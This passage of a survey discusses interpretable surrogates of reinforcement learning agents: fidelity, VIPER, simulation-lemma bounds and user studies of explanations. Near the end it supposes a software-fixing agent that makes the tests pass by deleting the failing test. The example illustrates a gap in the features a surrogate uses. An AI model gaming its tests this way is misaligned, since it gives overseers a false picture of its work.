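In earlier work by Bewley, Lawry and Richards, the largest trees matched a simulated driver's actions in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even with 99.9% fidelity, a tree that errs at random in one step out of 1,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error, and a single error at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

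A surrogate's fidelity on a chosen set of states depends heavily on which states are chosen. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates of Ms. Pac-Man agents to only 36 states per agent, one on the boundary between each pair of the game's nine actions. A linear formula over their 16 features has 17 coefficients, so it could fit 36 states fairly well and still be wrong in most of the game. Their follow-up with Pengfei Guo, *ReShap*, trains on every state the agent visited.

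For a surrogate of values or transitions, fidelity is the size of the prediction errors, and the choice of states and target both matter. A surrogate of the agent's value network could in principle reach zero error, but a surrogate of returns can't if the returns vary by chance. At the icy bridge, a perfect surrogate predicts 2, while each crossing returns either 10 or −10. Its predictions are therefore off by 9.6 on average, and a researcher who saw only that number would reject it. Comparing the average prediction with the average return over many visits to similar states is a better test.

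### When a small value error changes the action

People can read an action off a surrogate of Q-values by looking for the highest one. Suppose that each of the surrogate's values, written Q̂, is within ε of the agent's. Let a be the agent's best action and b any other. In the worst case, the surrogate underestimates a by ε and overestimates b by ε, so

Q̂(a) − Q̂(b) ≥ [Q(a) − ε] − [Q(b) + ε] = Q(a) − Q(b) − 2ε

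The right-hand side is above zero only if the agent's top two values differ by more than 2ε. Otherwise the surrogate may rank the wrong action first.

If two actions have values of 10.0 and 9.8, a surrogate with ε = 0.15 could give them values of 9.85 and 9.95, reversing their order. The difference of 0.2 is smaller than 2ε = 0.3, so an error of 1.5% is enough to change the action. At the icy bridge, going forward is also worth only 0.2 more than waiting, so the surrogate's errors there must stay below 0.1. At the dry bridge the difference is 0.8, so errors of almost 0.4 are safe.

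The surrogate can still rank two actions correctly when their values differ by less than 2ε. For example, if it overestimates both by 0.15, their order stays the same. If it does wrongly rank b first, b is at most 2ε worse. But a surrogate that chooses every action in an episode can lose this much at each step, so its total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 3 in this example if γ = 0.9.

This calculation is rarely possible from published results, because they report the average error and not the largest one. An average error of 0.15 over 100 states could mean that 99 values are exact and one is off by 15. This may partly explain why the Linear Model U-Tree could outscore trees with smaller average errors.

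### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

If mistakes differ so much in cost, a tree with few leaves should spend them on the states where a mistake is expensive. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used this idea to train action trees that could replace neural networks. Their method, VIPER, adapts an imitation method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. VIPER works in rounds:

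1. In the first round, the network plays several episodes and VIPER records its states and actions. In later rounds the latest tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state.
2. VIPER adds these records to those from earlier rounds and gives each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the cost of the worst available action.
3. It draws a new sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and CART grows a tree from the sample.

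After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. On the Atari game Pong, this took 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

A state with Q-values of 10.0 and 9.8 has a weight of 0.2, while one with values of 10 and −10 has a weight of 20, so the second state appears 100 times as often in the sample. If there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss from choosing the wrong one. A state with values of 10.0, 9.8 and −10 still has a weight of 20, even though confusing the first two actions reduces the value by only 0.2.

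Bastani and colleagues built an extreme case to show why counting mistakes isn't enough. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with, say, nine cells on either side. The right end gives a reward of 29.5. A turn just before the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the left end itself gives nothing. The best policy goes left and takes the turn.

| | Moves that match the best policy | Return |
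|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

Going left fails because of one mistake, walking past the turn. The other policy's nine mistakes together lower its return by 0.5. Bastani and colleagues proved that, in general, the average return a surrogate loses compared with the agent equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states s it visits and the actions a it takes there. This sum measures fidelity on the surrogate's own states, with each mistake weighted by the return it loses.

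The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on Pong, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no person can work through the deep ones. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that the trees perform badly when a tree is a poor match for the original policy.

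### What a proof about the tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can prove properties of them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, their tree of 31 nodes played perfectly. They had a solver check every allowed starting state, and it found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. After they added one rule at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

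The original network handled that starting state correctly, so only the tree failed there. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has failures of its own. Bewley criticises VIPER for using such proofs to draw conclusions about the network, because the tree learned from states that the network may never visit. Bewley is right that the proofs don't support such conclusions, but Bastani and colleagues state them for the tree, which they intend to use in place of the network. A proof that the tree never loses would apply to the network only if the two chose the same action in every state that the network can reach.

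### From one-step errors to value errors

For surrogates of rewards and dynamics, small errors at each step can add up to a large error in value. The simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002, limits how large. It requires that:

- the surrogate and the environment have the same states, actions and discount factor, with rewards between 0 and 1
- the same policy runs in both
- in every state, the surrogate's expected reward is within ε_R of the true one
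- in every state, the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states add up to at most ε_T, ignoring their signs.

The value of every state in the surrogate is then close to its true value:

|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The first term is the reward error, repeated over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the second term, ε_T/2 is the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong next state. ε_T is halved because it counts every misplaced amount twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. A misplaced step can lose the whole future value, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), and this can happen at every step of the horizon, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are much less serious than transition errors. For rewards up to R_max instead of 1, the version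 in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) multiplies the second term by R_max.

With γ = 0.9, no state can be worth more than 10. Suppose the surrogate's rewards are off by at most 0.01 and it misplaces 1% of the probability, so that ε_T = 0.02. The bound is 0.01/0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. This guarantee is tight enough to tell a state worth 8 from one worth 2, but not to compare two actions whose values differ by 0.2.

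The bound quickly gets worse as the surrogate does. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a better one under the same conditions:

|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two for a reward error of 0.01.

| Discount factor | Share of probability misplaced | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
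|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10 | 18.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In the last two rows, the original bound guarantees nothing, because no error could exceed the largest possible value.

These bounds are for one policy in two environments. When someone trains a new agent inside the surrogate, as in SINDy-RL, the agent's performance in reality falls short of the best possible agent's by at most twice the bound, since the surrogate may overestimate the policy that scores highest in it and underestimate the best one.

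### Why worst-case bounds are loose

The original proof adds the full one-step error at every step, even though only probability that is still in the right place can be newly misplaced. If a surrogate misplaces 10% per step, the errors in the proof add up to 100% after ten steps, as if the predictions were completely wrong. The predicted and true distributions actually still overlap by at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Lobel and Parr base their bound on this overlap.

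They also prove that their bound is the best possible under these conditions, because one pair of environments reaches it exactly. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the surrogate, that state gives slightly less reward. At each step there is also a small chance of moving permanently to a second state that gives no reward, so every error lowers the value and none is ever undone.

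Real surrogates usually make milder mistakes. Suppose one misplaces 10% of the probability at every step, but only confuses states whose true values differ by 0.5 or less. With γ = 0.9, each step then adds at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 to the error, for a total of at most 0.45. Lobel and Parr's bound for the same surrogate, with perfect rewards, is 4.7. The amount of probability a surrogate misplaces therefore matters less than whether the states it confuses have different values. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that any improvement has to come from what the model learns to minimise, because further analysis of the same bound won't help.

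The lemma's conditions are also hard to meet because they limit the error in *every* state, and an agent's records contain no evidence about states it never visited. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey adds a term for how much the policy under study differs from the policy that collected the data.

The measure of transition error is too strict for an equation that predicts a single next state. If a car moves to 1.000 and the equation predicts 1.001, the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so ε_T has its maximum value of 2 and the bound is useless. Lobel and Parr mention other results that measure distance between states instead, for environments where nearby states behave similarly. The ε_T bound doesn't apply to a Markov chain over regions, because the chain's states aren't those of the environment.

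### Surrogates that outscore their agents

*ReShap* gives both fidelity and return for several action surrogates. One of the agents is a DQN for the lunar lander. A decision tree and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the most probable action, gave these results:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent's actions | Return, as a share of the agent's |
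|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The less faithful surrogate earned almost twice the agent's reward, while the more faithful one, a tree, earned less than half the agent's reward. Both learned from the states the agent visited, with no extra weight on those where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The tree may have made its mistakes in states where they mattered more.

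Ratios like these exaggerate differences when the agent scores little, and ReShap counts this DQN among its weaker agents. A third surrogate, a linear regression, earned −1,471% of the agent's return. If the agent had averaged 200 points, the usual standard for solving the task, the linear regression would have averaged about −2,900. The agent's real score was therefore probably much lower, and doubling it may have required few extra points. The linear regression was also flawed because it treats action numbers as quantities. Actions 1, 2 and 3 fire the left, main and right engines, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

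*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That order is right for a surrogate meant to replace the agent, but not for one meant to explain it. A person who studied the logistic regression would predict the wrong action for 27% of the states and think the agent lands far better than it does. The tree's weakness as an explanation is that it predicts the wrong action more than one time in five, not that its return is low.

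*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports a similar result for another lunar lander agent, which averaged only 149 points while the tree that imitated it averaged 233. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the agent was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. By the usual standard, the tree solves the task and the agent doesn't, so nobody could tell from the tree's score that the agent falls short.

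### Testing a surrogate on new records

A fair test uses whole episodes left out of the surrogate's training data. Holding out random time steps is not enough, because successive states in an episode are nearly identical. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the steps at random, 96% of the test states have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and a tree can score well by memorising those neighbours.

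A surrogate's fidelity should also be compared with a baseline, such as always predicting the most common action or, for dynamics, predicting no change. One Ms. Pac-Man agent in *ReShap* took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf copies it perfectly, and *ReShap* rightly sets that result aside as uninformative.

A surrogate of dynamics should also predict several steps ahead. To test this, the researcher starts it from a recorded state, runs it for 5 or 20 steps on its own predictions, and compares the outcome with the record. In a random environment, the researcher has to compare many runs, for example by checking how often the surrogate and the agent end up in each region. This test would expose the misleading chain over regions A, B and C.

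Average scores barely reflect errors in rare states. If a state occurs once in 1,000 steps and the surrogate is wrong every time, its fidelity drops by only 0.1 percentage points. Ringer and Tokic found that rarely visited parts of a tree can be crucial to its reward. One of their pruning methods removes the least visited nodes first, so it replays the policy after each cut and rejects cuts that reduce reward too much. A surrogate used for explanation can be checked in a similar way by reporting the errors and the number of records for each leaf. Someone with a simulator can also deliberately start the agent in rare states.

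Measuring play performance also takes many episodes. If a surrogate completes 50 episodes without a failure, that rules out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Comparisons between surrogates can be just as uncertain. As Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for another version of the lander, its average score fell to 163.5 points at 126 leaves, then rose back to 206.4 at 32 leaves, with spreads of 150 and 91 points respectively. If these spreads are standard deviations, it would take nearly 70 episodes per tree to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

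The last test checks consistency, one of the four criteria from the 1990s. The researcher refits the surrogate to different samples of episodes and sees what stays the same. Two trees can make almost identical predictions with different splits, because a few records can decide which of two nearly equal cuts CART chooses. In that case a reader can rely on the predictions, but a feature's place at the top of the tree doesn't show that it matters most. Disagreement between refits is a useful warning, as with the SINDy-RL polynomials that diverged outside the flow's usual cycle.

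Agreement between refits is weaker evidence, because the refits can all share the same gap in the data. For example, the cautious robot crosses only on dry days, so no refit to its records would show the danger of ice.

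## What people can learn and do with these surrogates

A surrogate can match its agent closely without helping anyone who reads it. To test whether people learn from a surrogate, researchers have to show them the surrogate, or an explanation generated from it, and then ask questions with right answers. Several studies from 2018 to 2025 came close to this with models of value or dynamics, although most of the models were more complex than the trees and equations described so far.

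### Choosing what to ask

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people's ratings of their confidence or understanding are not enough to show that an explanation works. They recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or finding a change to the state that would alter its action. For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's score and how often the person and agent get in each other's way.

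The questions a study asks partly determine which explanation performs best. People can read the next action directly from a policy-only surrogate, so they need no understanding to predict it. Value and dynamics surrogates should help more with questions about what happens later, such as how likely the delivery robot is to end up in the river. To test whether they do, a study has to ask such questions and compare these surrogates with explanations that contain only actions.

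### Tracing an action to its goal

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested explanations based on how actions change the environment. Their agent played StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army, reduced to four actions and nine state variables. They specified the structure of a readable dynamics model by hand, drawing a graph of which variables affect which others under each action. For example, training marines adds soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units and buildings, which earns rewards. They then used simple regressions to estimate the size of each effect while the agent trained.

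To explain why the agent chose one action over another, the method follows the arrows from each action to the rewards and reports where the two chains differ. In one example, a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The explanation is that the agent needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The method leaves out most intermediate steps to keep answers short.

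The study had 120 participants in four equal groups. Each person watched five clips of the agent and could ask questions about its actions, then watched eight new clips and predicted what it would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chain from the action to the goal | 10.90 |
| The same kind of chain, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
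| Immediate effect of the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little that helped them predict. The simpler chain did significantly better than both no explanation and the immediate effect, but the more detailed chain did not.

These results support explaining an action by its goal, but they don't show that a model of dynamics works better than a model of actions, because no group received an action-only explanation. Even the "immediate effect" group read that an action was likely to increase some variable, which is a one-step prediction of the dynamics.

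The chains may also have taught people how StarCraft works rather than how this agent plays. Someone who learns that soldiers require barracks can guess a sensible player's next move, but might not be able to anticipate this agent's mistakes.

### Adding the action that comes later

People often mention the future when they explain an agent themselves. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent from 30 people. References to time, mostly to later actions, were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

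The follow-up also identifies a weakness in the earlier method, whose equations for the environment can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The new method therefore replaces the equations with a decision tree that imitates the agent's actions. It keeps the hand-drawn graph and adds a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict the later action that the current one makes possible. An explanation might be that the agent is training marines because it has too few soldiers, and that this will enable it to attack.

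The action tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did in all six test tasks. On Mountain Car, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the best equations. This is unsurprising, since only the tree was trained directly on the agent's choices.

In the user study, 90 people each saw three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. In the battle and rescue scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the shared building task, they chose their own next action to help the agent.

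| Correct answers | No explanation | Chain to the goal | Chain plus later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than the older chains only in the shared task, plausibly because a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing for, while an observer predicting the next action doesn't. The study changed the tree and the later action together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also had no group that saw only the reasons from the tree for an action, so it didn't test whether information about the future adds anything.

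### Showing the state the agent expected

Some agents already contain a model of their environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to explain failures. The paper adds a second model, trained on the same data in reverse order, that predicts the previous state instead of the next one. When a user names the action the agent should have taken, this reverse model generates an image of the state in which the agent would have taken it.

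To test the images of expected states, researchers asked 70 people to work out why a simulated agent had failed to make coffee from a fictional recipe. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something, for example by moving or removing an ingredient. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt, and 37 of the 70 also saw an image of the expected state beside each snapshot. Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

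People with the images found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The images helped in all four scenarios and did not make people significantly slower. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need. In that case, 27% of people with the images found the cause, compared with 3% of those without.

This gap is impressively large, but the experiment was unusually favourable to the method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The expected state therefore probably looked much like the original layout, and participants could look for differences. A plain picture of that layout might have helped them just as much. The comparison group received no explanation, so the study doesn't test action-only explanations. Both world models are neural networks with 25 million parameters each,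 and participants saw the reverse model's output rather than its workings.

### Expected rewards compared with the next action

The most direct comparison between value and action explanations comes from research on splitting a value into its parts. An ordinary value network gives one number, which doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, modified the network to predict the reward at each of the next N steps. For the first state of the four-state corridor, it would predict rewards of 1, 7, 1 and 1 instead of the single value 8.84.

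Predictions of future rewards can explain why two actions have similar values. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis (Towers, 2025), gives an example from the Atari game Seaquest. The network predicts that a reward will come almost immediately if the agent fires, and that a similar reward will come slightly later if it does nothing. After that, the two predictions are the same. People can read these predictions, but the network itself is still opaque, so it isn't an interpretable surrogate.

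In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) then tested whether such predictions help people understand an agent. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving, while the fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive. Each of 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation and tried to identify which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

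The study compared four explanations. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another was a chart of the expected rewards over the next 40 steps, with a short summary written by a language model. The other two covered only the next action, one as a text description and the other as a saliency map. People gave 400 answers for each explanation, about 100 per goal. The table shows how many answers were correct and how well people thought they understood each explanation.

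| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Total | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 213 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 140 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 115 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 91 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give about 100 correct answers. Explanations based on expected rewards led to 140 correct answers, compared with 115 for those based on the next action, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. A study would need nearly 900 answers per explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The thesis abstract calls both future-based explanations "significantly more effective", which is too strong for expected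 rewards.

The whole gap of 25 answers also comes from one goal, "lose a life", which people identified correctly 51 times with expected rewards and 26 times with the next action. On the other three goals combined, people got 89 answers right with each explanation. Towers and colleagues point out that "lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. The minus sign is useful information that the next action doesn't provide. But most people apparently couldn't use the size or timing of the rewards, which are the method's main advantage over a single value.

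The video did much better than either. It shows how the state changes while the agent acts, so its success suggests that closed-loop dynamics help people understand a goal. However, the video also shows a series of actions, and people may find videos easier to follow than text. A fairer test would present the future actions, states and rewards separately in the same medium.

The video uses no simplified model, so this result also gives surrogates a baseline to beat. A transition graph or a TripleTree is worth building for this purpose only if it helps people more than a few well-chosen recordings of the agent. Recordings leave room for improvement. When the agent was eating dots, more people thought it was pursuing pills and ghosts (46) than chose the right answer (41). Bewley and colleagues had warned about this weakness of demonstrations.

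### Preference, confidence and trust

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they learned from it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants rated the expected rewards as the hardest explanation to understand, but they answered more questions correctly with the expected rewards than with the next action or the saliency map. Participants with higher average confidence were only slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.16. Of the 48 "very confident" answers given with the next-action text, 21% were correct, which is worse than guessing.

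In the StarCraft study, people who saw the simpler chains predicted the agent's behavior better than those who read about immediate effects, and rated their explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying. But they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, and none of the explanations significantly changed people's trust in the agent.

Trust and satisfaction rose in the coffee study, and people reported less mental effort. It isn't clear that higher trust was the right response, since everyone had just watched the agent fail at four tasks. An explanation that reveals a fragile agent should arguably lower people's trust in it. To show that trust has improved, a study would need to include both reliable and unreliable agents and check that people trust the reliable ones more.

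Some studies measured only preference. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed a method for questions such as "why do you go up and then right, instead of right and then up?" It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions that the user asks about:

Q_alternative(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

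The bonus shrinks for states further from the current one, so the alternative policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behavior. The method simulates both policies with a model of the environment and describes the outcomes that differ, such as falling into a trap. Trained classifiers translate states into concepts a person would recognize, such as "next to a forest".

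In a pilot survey, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations and chose the more helpful one. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and explanations with plenty of information to those with very little. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the example was a simple grid where the best single action was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey didn't test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

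Contrasts like these are meant to keep explanations short, but the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations. The complete ones were never worse than contrastive ones when they were a reasonable size.

### Finding faults and comparing agents

A surrogate can be useful without a user study if it leads someone to a fact they can check. The clearest case so far is the hockey value tree, whose odd splits led Sun and colleagues to an error in their data processing. TripleTree's asymmetric lander is a weaker case because Bewley and Lawry did not compare the recorded episodes from the two sides. For comparing agents, the contrastive summaries of training suggest where behavior changed, and a researcher can check those episodes.

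A claim should count as a discovery only if it holds in episodes that were not used to build the surrogate. The researcher should write the claim down before looking at those episodes, because it is easy to find false patterns in a large surrogate. For example, a reader who checks all 450 leaves of the lander's tree and flags each return extreme enough to occur by chance 5% of the time will flag about 22 leaves even if there is no real pattern.

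Confirming a fault found with a surrogate shows that the surrogate was useful, but not that people needed it. They might have found the same fault in the agent's average score, a plot of returns against each state variable, an action tree or an hour of video. The case for value and dynamics surrogates is strongest when these simpler tools miss the fault, as an action tree would have missed the hockey error.

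Researchers could run a more systematic test by planting faults in agents. Singh and colleagues knew what they had changed in the kitchen, and Towers and colleagues knew which goal each agent had, so both could mark answers as right or wrong. Researchers could similarly train some landers with a known weakness on one side and others without it. Separate groups of analysts would receive action trees, TripleTrees or recordings. The researchers would count the faults each group found and those it reported in healthy agents, because otherwise an analyst who always suspected a fault would appear to do well.

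### How large a model people can follow

Participants in the studies above saw a sentence or two, a small diagram, a few images or a short video, so the results don't show how well someone could understand an entire surrogate with hundreds of leaves. A participant who reads a good answer to one question may know nothing about the rest of the agent's behavior.

Researchers often measure readability by a tree's depth or number of leaves, the number of regions in a graph, or the number of terms in an equation. These measures are easy to compare, but they reflect different kinds of effort, since depth matters for explaining one decision and the number of leaves matters for an overview. Even at 15 seconds per leaf, reading all 450 leaves of the lander's tree would take nearly two hours, and the reader would still have to remember how they fit together.

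The counts also don't measure whether the features are meaningful, so a ten-leaf tree that splits on pixels appears as readable as one that splits on speed. A short equation can also be misleading. For example, SINDy-RL's equation for the cart has three overlapping force terms.

The action trees in the follow-up StarCraft study were far smaller than most of the value trees described earlier. The researchers allowed only as many leaves as the agent had actions, and compared these trees with trees of unlimited size:

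| Task | Most leaves allowed | Accuracy | Accuracy with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Taxi | 6 | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 97.4% | 86.0% |

A tree with a single split could therefore predict nearly all of an agent's actions on Cart Pole, whereas published trees for Q-values on the same task needed between 45 and several hundred leaves. The agents were different, but the contrast shows that a value surrogate can take much more reading. A small tree isn't necessarily a good explanation, since the lander's tree was wrong about more than a quarter of its actions. The unlimited StarCraft tree's drop in accuracy suggests it had fitted chance details in its training data.

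A direct way to find how large a tree people can use would be to build trees of 4, 16, 64 and 256 leaves for the same agent and give each size to a different group. Each group should answer questions from across the whole state space, such as which of two states has the higher value or where the agent will probably go next. Larger trees contain more accurate answers, but people will make more mistakes reading them, so the best size is the one with which people answer most accurately. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, although they warn that response times are noisy.

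### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent reads text and acts by writing text or using tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment. The user studies above tested agents in games and simulations, so they don't show whether value and dynamics surrogates would work for language-model agents. The main obstacle is that trees and equations need a fixed list of variables, while the state of a language-model agent includes the entire conversation and everything its tools have returned. It may also include files and web pages that the agent hasn't opened.

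Long conversations are rarely identical, so someone would first have to describe each state with a few features that different conversations can share. For an agent that fixes software, these might be whether the tests pass, how many commands have failed and how many steps remain. Classifiers like those van der Waa and colleagues use to translate states into concepts could extract these features. The agent's actions would also need to be grouped, for example into editing a file, running a test and searching for information.

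Such features can leave out what matters most. Suppose the tests pass in two conversations, but the agent fixed the fault in one and deleted the failing test in the other. A tree whose only feature is whether the tests pass would put both in the same leaf and predict the same return. The hidden ice on the bridge posed the same problem, but a missing detail is harder to notice when it could be anywhere in thousands of words.

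Returns would also be scarce, because many such tasks give a single result at the end. If an agent makes 50 attempts of 40 steps each, the records contain 2,000 steps but only 50 results. If a leaf covers steps from 25 attempts, about half of them successful, its predicted success rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, however many steps the leaf contained.

Researchers can often save a copy of a software environment and restart from it, which is an advantage over working with a physical robot. They could then collect data from repeated runs and untried actions, which an agent's ordinary records lack, but they would still have to find features that capture the important differences between states.
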